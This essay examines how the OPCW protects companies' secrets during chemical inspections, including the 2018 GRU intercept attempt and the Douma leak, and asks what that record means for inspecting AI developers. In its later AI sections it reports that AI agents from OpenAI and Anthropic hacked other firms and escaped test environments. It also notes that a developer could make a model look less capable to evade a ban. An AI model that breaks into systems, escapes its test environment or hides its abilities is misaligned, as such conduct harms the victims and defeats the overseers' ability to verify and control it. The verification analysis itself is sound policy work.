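No chemical company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret through an OPCW inspection. How reassuring this is depends on how many plants the inspectors have visited, how much they saw, and whether anyone would have noticed a leak. The two most serious known threats to the OPCW's confidential information came in 2018 and 2019, and both concerned investigations of chemical attacks rather than industry.

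### About 5,000 inspections

The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). InDepthNews' *All Stakeholders Have a Role to Play* put the total at 4,232, apparently in mid-2022. These two counts and the OPCW's yearly figures imply a total of 4,880 to 4,990 by the end of 2025. Inspectors had completed another 45 by early March 2026, so the total very probably passed 5,000 later that year.

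The OPCW has published figures for each year from 2015 to 2024, including the number of inspections in which chemists took and analysed samples.

| Year | Industry inspections | With sampling and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 11 |
| 2016 | 241 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 10 |
| 2018 | 241 | 9 |
| 2019 | 241 | 6 |
| 2020 | 82 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 0 |
| 2023 | 196 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 6 |
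| Total | 1,923 | 55 |

Member governments set a target for inspections in the OPCW's budget. The OPCW carried out 241 a year until the Covid-19 pandemic, which cut the number by two-thirds. Inspections have not returned to the old level, partly because the targets are now lower. The 2023 budget allowed for 200 inspections, and the OPCW fell four short because of "operational constraints" that it said were outside its control.

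In 2025 the OPCW again carried out 200 inspections, in 39 countries. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. But Fernando Arias warned in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that inspectors might not be able to complete the 2026 plan. He blamed worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

Sampling had become less common even before the pandemic, and it almost stopped for four years. Over the whole decade, inspectors analysed samples in about 3 per cent of their visits. The risk of a mass spectrometer revealing a company's confidential information has been small, mainly because the OPCW has rarely used one.

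### Which plants inspectors visit, and what they find

At the end of 2024, 5,072 facilities in 80 countries were open to routine inspection. The chance of a visit depended heavily on the type of plant. The last column below shows the OPCW's total inspector days divided by the number of visits. An inspector day is one inspector's work for one day.

| Type of facility | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector days per visit |
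|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

At these rates, inspectors would visit a Schedule 2 site such as the ink factory about every five and a half years. They would visit the average plant making unlisted chemicals once every 32 years, and many such plants will close without ever being inspected.

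The inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024, meaning that missing records or denied access never prevented them from reaching a conclusion. Eleven inspections produced issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declarations. Mistakes in declarations led to three visits to plants that were not subject to inspection.

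The trade figures had worse problems than the plants. Governments declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold in 2023, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them, or 70 per cent. Most of these probably reflect differences in how two countries count rather than missing chemicals. Still, the OPCW may be unable to account for all the thiodiglycol that crosses borders, even if its inspection of the ink factory finds no problems.

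To save money, the OPCW often sends a team to more than one site on the same trip. In 2024 it ran 54 of these sequential missions, 42 of them within a single country. This practice poses a slight confidentiality problem. An inspector could enter one company's control room two days after learning a competitor's reactor temperature. Even if she never mentions it, knowing it could influence the questions she asks.

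### What the OPCW reports about leaks

The Conference of the States Parties considered the Director-General's annual report on the handling of confidential information in 2024 at its November 2025 session, and the Executive Council considered the report for 2025 in March 2026. Neither the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) nor its *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists any statement by a delegation on the subject, although both list dozens on Syria. A government whose chemical industry had recently lost a valuable secret would probably have complained, though perhaps in private.

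The OPCW publishes one figure on mistakes, a count of incidents in which States Parties made errors in handling confidential information. It counted 10 in 2024, down from 25 in 2023, and credits the improvement to training its security office gave National Authorities. It doesn't describe the incidents or give a matching figure for its own staff.

Such an error might be an official sending a Protected document by ordinary e-mail. Some of the 35 incidents may well have involved company data, since much of what governments send to The Hague consists of industrial declarations. The evidence therefore does not show that the system has never failed, only that no known failure has exposed a company's secrets to a competitor.

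The Confidentiality Commission, which considers disputes over breaches, appears never to have heard a real case. Nobody had brought one by 2016, and there is no sign of one since. In May 2024 Melono told the members that they were well equipped to do their job "if called upon". In November 2025 the Conference noted the report of the Commission's 27th meeting but did not mention any dispute.

The Commission's lack of cases is only weak evidence that nothing has leaked. A company cannot start a case, and its government would gain little from one. A company that suspected a leak would do better to sue the competitor, and if the two settled out of court, the public might never hear of it.

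### The Russian operation of April 2018

On 10 April 2018, four Russian men with diplomatic passports arrived in the Netherlands. The Dutch authorities later identified them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Three days later, the men parked a hired car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. An antenna under a coat in the boot was pointed at the building and connected to equipment that could intercept Wi-Fi traffic and capture users' login details.

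Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation that day, confiscated the equipment and sent the four men back to Moscow. The Dutch government made the case public in October 2018, and on the same day the United States announced criminal charges against seven GRU officers, including these four. Russia denied wrongdoing, and its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, described the trip as routine.

The OPCW was then working on two cases embarrassing for Russia. It had just confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England, and was preparing to send a team to Douma, Syria, where the Syrian government, a Russian ally, was accused of a chemical attack. According to the Dutch authorities, the men had planned to travel on to Spiez, Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW.

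An intruder inside the OPCW's systems could have looked for companies' declarations as well as evidence about nerve agents, though the men were probably not interested in companies' catalysts. Staff passwords might have been a useful first step toward the separate network for classified documents, but they would not necessarily have opened it.

The Confidentiality Annex offers little protection against this kind of attack. It regulates what staff and governments do with information, but a foreign intelligence service has not signed a secrecy agreement. Dutch counterintelligence stopped the 2018 attack on the OPCW, and the attackers had taken an unusual risk by coming so close to the building. Attackers who work from another country are harder to catch, and the host country cannot expel them.

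The attacks have continued. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious e-mails. Most were presumably ordinary spam and fraud, but Arias also described an advanced malware campaign, which the OPCW detected and blocked. He warned that such a campaign, if successful, could give attackers full control of the organisation's information systems or access to confidential information.

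On 3 December 2021, a violent group got inside the OPCW's headquarters. The OPCW has not reported that the intruders took any documents. It has since rebuilt its lobby with turnstiles and floor-to-ceiling glass panels. It still needed new gates, a stronger perimeter fence and better intrusion detection, at a cost of €6 million, and expected construction to start at the end of 2026.

### The leaked Douma assessment

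The second case began on 7 April 2018, when dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were attacking. The OPCW was preparing to investigate the deaths as a possible chemical attack when the Russians arrived. Its Fact-Finding Mission, which investigates reports of such attacks in Syria, published its final report on 1 March 2019. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine.

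Two gas cylinders found in the town were central to the dispute that followed. If they had fallen from the air, the Syrian government was almost certainly responsible, because the rebels had no aircraft. Around 13 May 2019, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, made up of academics critical of Western policy on Syria, published an OPCW inspector's engineering assessment on its website. The inspector thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from the air.

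The Director-General opened an investigation in July. His deputy led it, using outside investigators who interviewed 29 people and examined e-mails and other electronic evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) came out the following February. It calls the two suspects, who had both left the OPCW, Inspector A and Inspector B.

Inspector A wrote the assessment. According to the investigators, he was never a member of the Fact-Finding Mission but helped it from the command post in Damascus, for example by taking measurements and samples. In July 2018 he contacted companies about an engineering study of the cylinders. The mission's team leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. The investigators found that he decided to finish the study on his own and, from August, enlisted professors at a university, who believed they were working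 for the OPCW.

He met the professors twice outside the Netherlands while on leave, and they exchanged drafts through his personal Gmail account. He also gave them a USB drive that he said held only publicly available material. A forensic analysis found that it contained documents and images classified at the time as Highly Protected. Back at the OPCW, he showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

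Inspector B helped draft the mission's interim report and left the OPCW at the end of August 2018. The investigators found that he kept approaching former colleagues, including some who were not entitled to Highly Protected information about Douma, to discuss that information. As late as August 2019, he was trying to recruit staff to a campaign against the final report.

The OPCW concluded that both men had deliberately broken the confidentiality rules and that the breaches were serious, but it did not have enough evidence to show that either had given the assessment to the website.

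### The inspectors' side

Both inspectors believed that the OPCW had ignored or suppressed evidence. Inspector A said in a video statement to a meeting of UN Security Council members in January 2020 that by the time of the interim report in July 2018, the team had serious doubts that a chemical attack had taken place. In his view, the final report contradicted what the team had understood then. WikiLeaks had already published an internal e-mail from June 2018 containing a complaint that a draft of the interim report misrepresented the facts. Supporters of the two men consider them whistleblowers.

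The OPCW replied that neither man had seen most of the evidence. The mission did the bulk of its analysis in the last seven months of its investigation. Inspector A was no longer helping it by then, and Inspector B was no longer at the OPCW for most of that time. In late 2018 the mission consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. The OPCW also pointed out that Inspector B had first raised concerns about the interim report but then agreed to it in writing. In January 2023 another OPCW team went further than the Fact-Finding Mission and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

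An unauthorised disclosure breaches the confidentiality rules whatever its motive, so Inspector A could have been right about the cylinders in Douma and still have had no right to hand over the USB drive. The forensic evidence of a breach from the drive is hard to explain away. The OPCW's account of the two inspectors' motives and importance is less reliable, because the organisation was judging critics of its own work. Inspector A did not respond to an invitation to comment on the draft findings, and Inspector B set conditions that the OPCW would not accept, so the investigators heard neither man's defence.

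### What Douma means for a company's secrets

The OPCW's internal controls worked poorly in this case. Despite the restrictions on Highly Protected material, Inspector A put some on a USB drive and gave it to outsiders. The OPCW seems to have learned of this only because the assessment appeared on a website months later.

The investigation did better, establishing in about seven months, and in some detail, who had shown what to whom. But the breach procedure gave the OPCW no power to make former employees answer questions. The published remedies were compulsory training, a yearly statement by staff that they understood their obligations, and a review of the rules, including a comparison with six other international organisations. The OPCW did not mention lifting anyone's immunity or referring the case to a prosecutor.

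The Douma assessment became public because someone wanted people to read it. If Inspector A had instead given a competitor a drive full of process diagrams, the competitor would have kept it secret, because industrial espionage is profitable only while nobody knows about it. Nothing would have appeared on a website, and quite possibly there would have been no investigation.

Motive is another important difference. The two inspectors thought their employer was misleading the world about a massacre, and an inspector is unlikely to feel that strongly about the yield of an ink plant. An inspector might leak a company's secrets for money or by accident, but the Douma case is little evidence of how common either would be.

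### How much a clean record proves

Even if none of the 1,923 industry inspections from 2015 to 2024 led to a serious leak of company secrets, the risk may not be zero. If each inspection has a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of no leaks is (1 − *p*)^1,923, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.16 per cent. A clean record would be surprising if the risk were any higher.

The figure of 0.16 per cent is a 95 per cent upper bound, the highest risk reasonably compatible with the record. The actual risk could be far lower. A risk of 0.16 per cent would mean one leak in about 640 inspections, or roughly one every three years at the current pace.

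This calculation unrealistically assumes that someone notices every leak. Even a company that found its recipe in a competitor's product might blame a former employee rather than an inspector who spent a day there four years earlier. If only one leak in ten comes to light, the upper bound rises tenfold, to about 1.6 per cent, which would allow for three leaks a year, nearly all of them unknown to the victims. One in ten is a guess, however. If the true figure were one in a hundred, the bound would be 16 per cent and the clean record would give companies almost no reassurance.

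The calculation also treats inspections as independent of one another. But a corrupt inspector could steal from every plant she visited, so it may make more sense to count inspectors than inspections. If, say, 200 people carried out the decade's visits and none sold a secret, the upper bound would be 1.5 per cent for each inspector, even assuming that every sale would have come to light. That is less reassuring than one chance in 640, especially for a company that received a team of three.

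A recipe stolen in 2024 might not appear in a competitor's product until 2028, so a clean record for the most recent inspections is weaker evidence than one for older inspections. Including the years before 2015 would help, and a clean record over all 4,900 or so inspections would lower the first bound to about 0.06 per cent. But it would mean relying on what companies and officials remember from as far back as 1997.

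Finally, the numbers cover only leaks that result from inspections. Governments had declared 5,502 facilities by the end of 2024, and the OPCW holds data on plants that no inspector has visited. A hacker in The Hague or a careless official in a foreign ministry could expose many companies at once, and the number of inspections does not measure that risk.

Even the more pessimistic figure of 1.6 per cent may be tolerable for most companies. A plant making unlisted chemicals has about a 3 per cent chance of being inspected each year, so its yearly risk of losing a secret through an inspection would be at most about 0.05 per cent. Most such companies probably face a greater risk of losing secrets through their own employees.

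### Did little leak because inspectors saw little?

A simpler explanation for the clean record is that inspectors may have learned hardly anything worth stealing. In 2024, 147 of the 200 inspections were at Schedule 3 plants or plants making unlisted chemicals, where inspectors normally stay no longer than 24 hours and see records only by agreement. The average of eight or ten inspector days per visit is higher than that limit suggests, presumably in part because it includes travel, preparation and reports.

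Inspections at Schedule 2 sites and inspections with sampling are the most likely to reveal a secret, but there are few of either. The OPCW inspected 49 Schedule 2 sites in 2023, 42 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. If we again suppose that no secret leaked, the same calculation gives much weaker guarantees for these small groups.

| Inspections | Number | Upper bound if every leak is noticed | Upper bound if one in ten is noticed |
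|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2015 to 2024 | 1,923 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| Schedule 2, 2023 to 2025 | 140 | 2.1% | 21% |
| With sampling, 2015 to 2024 | 55 | 5.3% | 53% |

The high figures reflect the small number of inspections and are not evidence that a fifth of Schedule 2 inspections leak. A longer series for Schedule 2 would lower its bound. The figures do show, however, that the total of 1,923 consists mainly of short visits to plants where inspectors had limited access.

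The Douma case gives the objection some further support. Investigations in Syria and other non-routine missions took up 820 inspector days in 2024, compared with 2,223 for industry inspections. Yet the only publicly known serious breach by staff came from this smaller part of the OPCW's work, where staff handle a great deal of sensitive material for months at a time. The case shows that signed secrecy agreements are not enough on their own. It does not show that staff would treat a company's secrets the same way, because the motives were so different.

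Even a short visit can do harm. The Monsanto engineer at Luling learned a good deal in two and a half days, and inspectors at Schedule 2 sites can stay for up to four days. Real inspectors mostly come to do a job rather than to spy, but over nearly 30 years and some 5,000 visits, a few of them must have seen things that a competitor would have paid for. No sale of such information is known, which is at least mild evidence that inspectors are discreet.

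The objection also matters less to companies than to anyone trying to explain why the system succeeded. The Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to collect as little information as it can, so that part of the annex worked if inspectors saw little. A plant manager whose recipe stayed secret has no reason to care whether the inspector was honest or never saw it. But the record is much better evidence that limiting access protects secrets than that inspectors can be trusted with them.

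The OPCW could distinguish between these explanations faster by repeating Monsanto's experiment at a few volunteer plants each year than by continuing the same inspections. The expert who played the spy would report only to the plant's owner, who could then tell the OPCW how much the expert had learned without revealing what.

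## Proposals and powers to inspect AI developers, 2023 to 2026

No treaty provides for international inspections of AI companies. Researchers have proposed such inspections since 2023, and several of their plans borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The European Union can demand access to powerful commercial models, and Anthropic, a leading developer, has let outside evaluators work inside the company. The big developers have endorsed outside checks before anyone has settled the rules, as the chemical industry did in 1989.

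### What an AI developer keeps secret

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples, as a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The finished weights are probably the developer's most valuable secret, because anyone who copies them can run the model on rented chips, whereas someone who steals a catalyst recipe needs a chemical plant to use it.

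A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the size of such files may at least make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect.

Training methods are more like the reaction conditions in a chemical plant. They include the model's design, the settings of the training run and the order of the training data. An engineer can remember one good idea and leave with it, as Monsanto's engineer could have done at Luling. Developers also guard their training data, some of which they have licensed or paid experts to write.

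The hardware layout is harder to hide from a visitor. The number of chips in a data centre and how they are connected suggest how large a model the company can train next. Developers also keep quiet about what their unreleased models can do, because a rival that learns a method has worked knows it is worth trying.

Customer data is different because much of it is other people's secrets. If the ink maker asks a chatbot how to improve its ink, part of the recipe ends up on the developer's servers.

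Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count any unauthorised access to sensitive information as a leak, whether or not it becomes public. This is about as broad as the OPCW's definition of a breach. They add that governments negotiating past agreements worried mainly about leaks that endangered their security, and less about trade secrets. The weights of an advanced model can be a trade secret, and leaking them can also endanger security, so a developer's government may want to protect them even more than the company does.

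### Intrusions without inspectors

Companies' secrets are already at risk, even without inspectors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and three other firms.

These hacks fit the Office of Technology Assessment's argument about chemical plants, that a spy has easier ways to gain access than joining an inspectorate. An inspector would be one more person with access, in addition to the many employees and suppliers who already have some.

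But the hacks should also worry anyone designing an inspectorate. Its files would hold the secrets of several developers, and an AI agent that can break into a technology company might be able to break into a new international body.

### Checking a cap on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a standard language model it is roughly

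*C* = 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A developer could prove that it had respected a cap by disclosing *N* and *D*, but competitors would like to know both.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a less revealing method called compute accounting. Inspectors first establish how many chips a data centre has, then check that the developer's declared uses leave too little capacity for a forbidden training run.

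Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations. A data centre has 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it runs them at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, which comes to about 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer can show that 1.2 × 10²⁶ of these were used to answer customers and run small experiments, 0.36 × 10²⁶ is unexplained, which is too little to break the cap. The mass balance for thiodiglycol uses the same reasoning.

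Checking the declared uses is difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running a sample of them in a data centre that both sides trust, which would require loading the developer's code and data onto a machine there. Measuring the chips' power consumption would reveal less about the code and data, but they doubt it could reliably identify what the chips were doing if a government tried to cheat.

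They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

A developer could still split a forbidden run across several sites. Three data centres like the one above would together have about 1.07 × 10²⁶ unexplained operations, slightly more than the cap. Inspectors would therefore need to consider all of a developer's sites together, perhaps including quite small ones.

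### Checking a safety test or a ban

Another possible rule would require developers to test how much each new model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction before releasing it. The testers would need to question the model and read its answers, but not to know how the company had trained it.

The testers would need to know that they had the right model, since a developer could submit a safer one than it planned to sell. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved. The software could confirm that the weights match those of the model on sale without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The testers would need to keep their questions secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart warned that existing chips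 might not withstand attacks by a determined government and that the science of testing models was still at an early stage.

A ban on a dangerous capability would be the hardest of the three rules to check. If governments banned models that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, inspectors would have to find every model that might have this ability, including those still in the laboratory, and show that each one lacked it. A developer would have a reason to make a model look less capable than it was. Testers might therefore want to retrain a copy to check for a hidden ability, which would require much more control over the weights than asking the model questions would.

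The table gives a rough idea of what inspectors would need under each rule.

| Secret | Cap on training compute | Required safety test | Ban on a capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A machine may need them to re-run samples | A machine runs the model; testers need no copy | Testers may have to retrain a copy |
| Training methods | Only for the re-run samples | No | Possibly, to see whether the developer taught the ability |
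| Training data | Only for the re-run samples | No | Possibly, to look for dangerous material |
| Hardware layout | Yes, at least the number of chips and their location | Very little | Yes, to look for undeclared models |
| Unreleased capabilities | No | Yes, in the area the test covers | Yes, in every model that might have the ability |
| Customer data | Totals, and perhaps some samples | No | Perhaps, if the ban also covers use |

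A compute cap reveals the least about what a model can do, but it is the least direct way to prevent harm. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect proof of a model's training compute would not show that the cap addressed the danger. They also limit most of their methods to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Training a leading model takes that many chips, but running a stolen or hidden copy may take fewer, so a ban could fail at a scale too small for inspectors to notice.

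### Plans for inspections

In the most detailed studies, machines would do much of an inspector's work. Baker and colleagues used an International Atomic Energy Agency framework to identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect cheating by itself. Three of the layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Software would analyse most of the technical data, so a person might never see it.

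Much of this equipment did not exist when they wrote in 2025. They thought the technical layers would be easy to get around until substantial further research was done, and that the layers that depend on people were the most ready to use. Scher and Thiergart similarly wrote that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The sooner governments want an agreement, the more they will have to rely on people inspecting data centres in person, which creates a problem for confidentiality.

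*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements. It makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions will be more robust, according to a summary from IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of governments or companies. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, has the same aim. No one has yet tried such tools against a government with a strong reason to cheat, so companies would have to trust that the tools work, as well as trusting the inspection staff.

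*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the OPCW as its model and proposes audits of large data centres, monitoring built into chips, and challenge inspections of sites suspected of exceeding a compute limit. Cloud companies would supply usage logs linked to their customers' verified identities. This would be more intrusive than the German trial inspection of 1989, in which managers covered customers' names.

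*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also treats the Convention's schedules and its control of precursors as a useful precedent, comparing chips to the precursor thiodiglycol. It describes the comparison as limited, partly because someone with access to model weights can copy and distribute them without moving anything physical.

Several proposals give challenge inspections a prominent place. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists them among the ways to check data centres, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes the OPCW's authority to conduct them as crucial to the Convention's effectiveness. Their effect is hard to demonstrate because no State Party has ever requested a challenge inspection, though the threat of one may have deterred some cheating.

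*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pays more attention to what companies might lose. It notes that US drug makers lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. To avoid similar opposition, it proposes restricting inspections to the largest data centres. Inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring equipment. This resembles the random selection that managed access allows in a chemical plant, and it would probably reveal very little confidential information.

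*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which the inspecting body would have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, including inspection results, unfiltered. The paper also quotes a clause from nuclear safeguards that requires "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The sharing requirement is difficult to reconcile with this clause because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so each government would receive the secrets of its own companies' competitors. The OPCW, by contrast, routinely sends other governments only redacted declarations.

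The draft is designed this way because neither superpower is likely to stop building advanced AI on the word of an international body whose evidence it can't see. Chemical weapons were much less important to the balance of power by 1992, so governments could more easily leave the details to the OPCW.

The earlier proposals were mostly general. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop, cited the Convention as an example of third-party verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since the Second World War that required verification. One was the Convention, and the other was the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which governments have since abandoned. There are therefore few precedents in private industry.

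Auditing under national law would avoid the need for a treaty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' claims about safety and security, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". It argues that developers can currently strongly influence when such assessments happen, what they cover and whether they are published. It adds that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against. The Convention gave OPCW inspectors a declaration to check, but most AI developers have nothing as specific for auditors to check.

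### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Office can use independent experts and require access to the model through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, "including source code". The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

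Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers access to a model rather than entry to a building, so its powers are closer to a laboratory test than to a plant inspection. They are better suited to enforcing a required safety test than a compute cap, because someone would have to count chips to verify a cap.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The OPCW has a similar duty to request as little information as possible, but it can keep a factory's inspection report for decades. The EU may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them.

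A developer harmed by a leak would have a remedy against the EU that a chemical company does not have against the OPCW. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union to compensate for any damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. The developer would still have to prove a serious breach and the size of its loss. An official who sold model weights for private gain might also not count as performing official duties, and the same problem arises with a corrupt OPCW inspector.

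These powers may soon face their first real test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, October 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacks of other firms. On 6 December, according to Stanciuc, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could begin that month.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the agents' escapes from test environments. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. If they are right, the EU could examine a product on sale but might be unable to examine a more dangerous model that had not been released. This would help developers protect their most valuable secrets, but also conceal anything else they wanted to hide.

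### Testing by invitation

Governments also test models by agreement with developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models on a voluntary basis. According to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by the newsletter writer tomsmilton, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

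Voluntary testing puts a company's secrets at less risk than a treaty would, because the company chooses whom to trust with them. It also excludes most governments. An official in Brazil or India who wanted to know whether Mythos was safe would have had to rely on American or British testers, or on Anthropic. Companies might prefer this arrangement, but it resembles the self-policing that Western governments rejected when the Soviet Union proposed it for chemical weapons.

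Private evaluators sometimes see more. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

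METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The OPCW tells the public much less about individual chemical plants. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement of what that evidence meant.

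The arrangement let outsiders see Anthropic's information while protecting it from publication. It is weak evidence of how an inspectorate would perform, because Anthropic had invited METR and could presumably decline to invite it again. OPCW inspectors do not depend on chemical companies for invitations.

### What the companies have offered

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the framework's four layers of oversight already included external audits and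 that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

Anthropic had gone further that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower AI development and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promised such evaluators the same kind of access to processes, systems and data that its internal risk teams have. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures, such as the share of the company's research that AI now does.

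Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He now wanted legislation based on five principles, including audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A chemical company would hardly have offered an OPCW inspector such employee-like access. But Anthropic can choose its evaluators, and it may be less willing to give the same access to officials from a country where its competitors are based.

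OpenAI's leaders concentrated on limits. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

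On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and said that pausing work on its most capable models in September had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

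They had been more specific about inspections three years earlier. In a May 2023 statement, Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and require audits. They wanted it to cover only systems far beyond existing technology, and worried that including weaker ones would "water down the focus", as The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported.

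Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, which developers rarely disclose, and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss, while an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after the first stage of training and does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models more dangerous through reinforcement learning.

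The measure would help protect confidentiality, since an inspector would need only one number for each model. To trust that number, however, the inspector would have to run the raw version of the model, which companies seldom release, on text the developer had not used in training. Someone would also have to check that the developer had no better model elsewhere.

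## Which chemical rules would work at an AI developer

The argument for using the Chemical Weapons Convention as a template for AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chemical companies had valuable secrets.
2. The confidentiality rules protected those secrets.
3. Similar rules can protect an AI developer's secrets.
4. AI developers can therefore accept inspection.

The first premise is true. Companies reported attempts to steal their processes, and the trial inspection of Monsanto's Luling plant showed that a visitor could learn enough in two and a half days to help a competitor.

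The second premise is probably true, but largely because inspectors saw so little. Most visits were short, and inspectors analysed samples in about 3 per cent of all visits. An AI inspectorate that copied the OPCW's rules but gave its staff unrestricted access to a developer's servers could not cite the chemical record as reassurance.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which holds better for some rules than for others. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that developers would gain something from inspection. Chemical companies had reasons to admit inspectors besides it being safe to do so.

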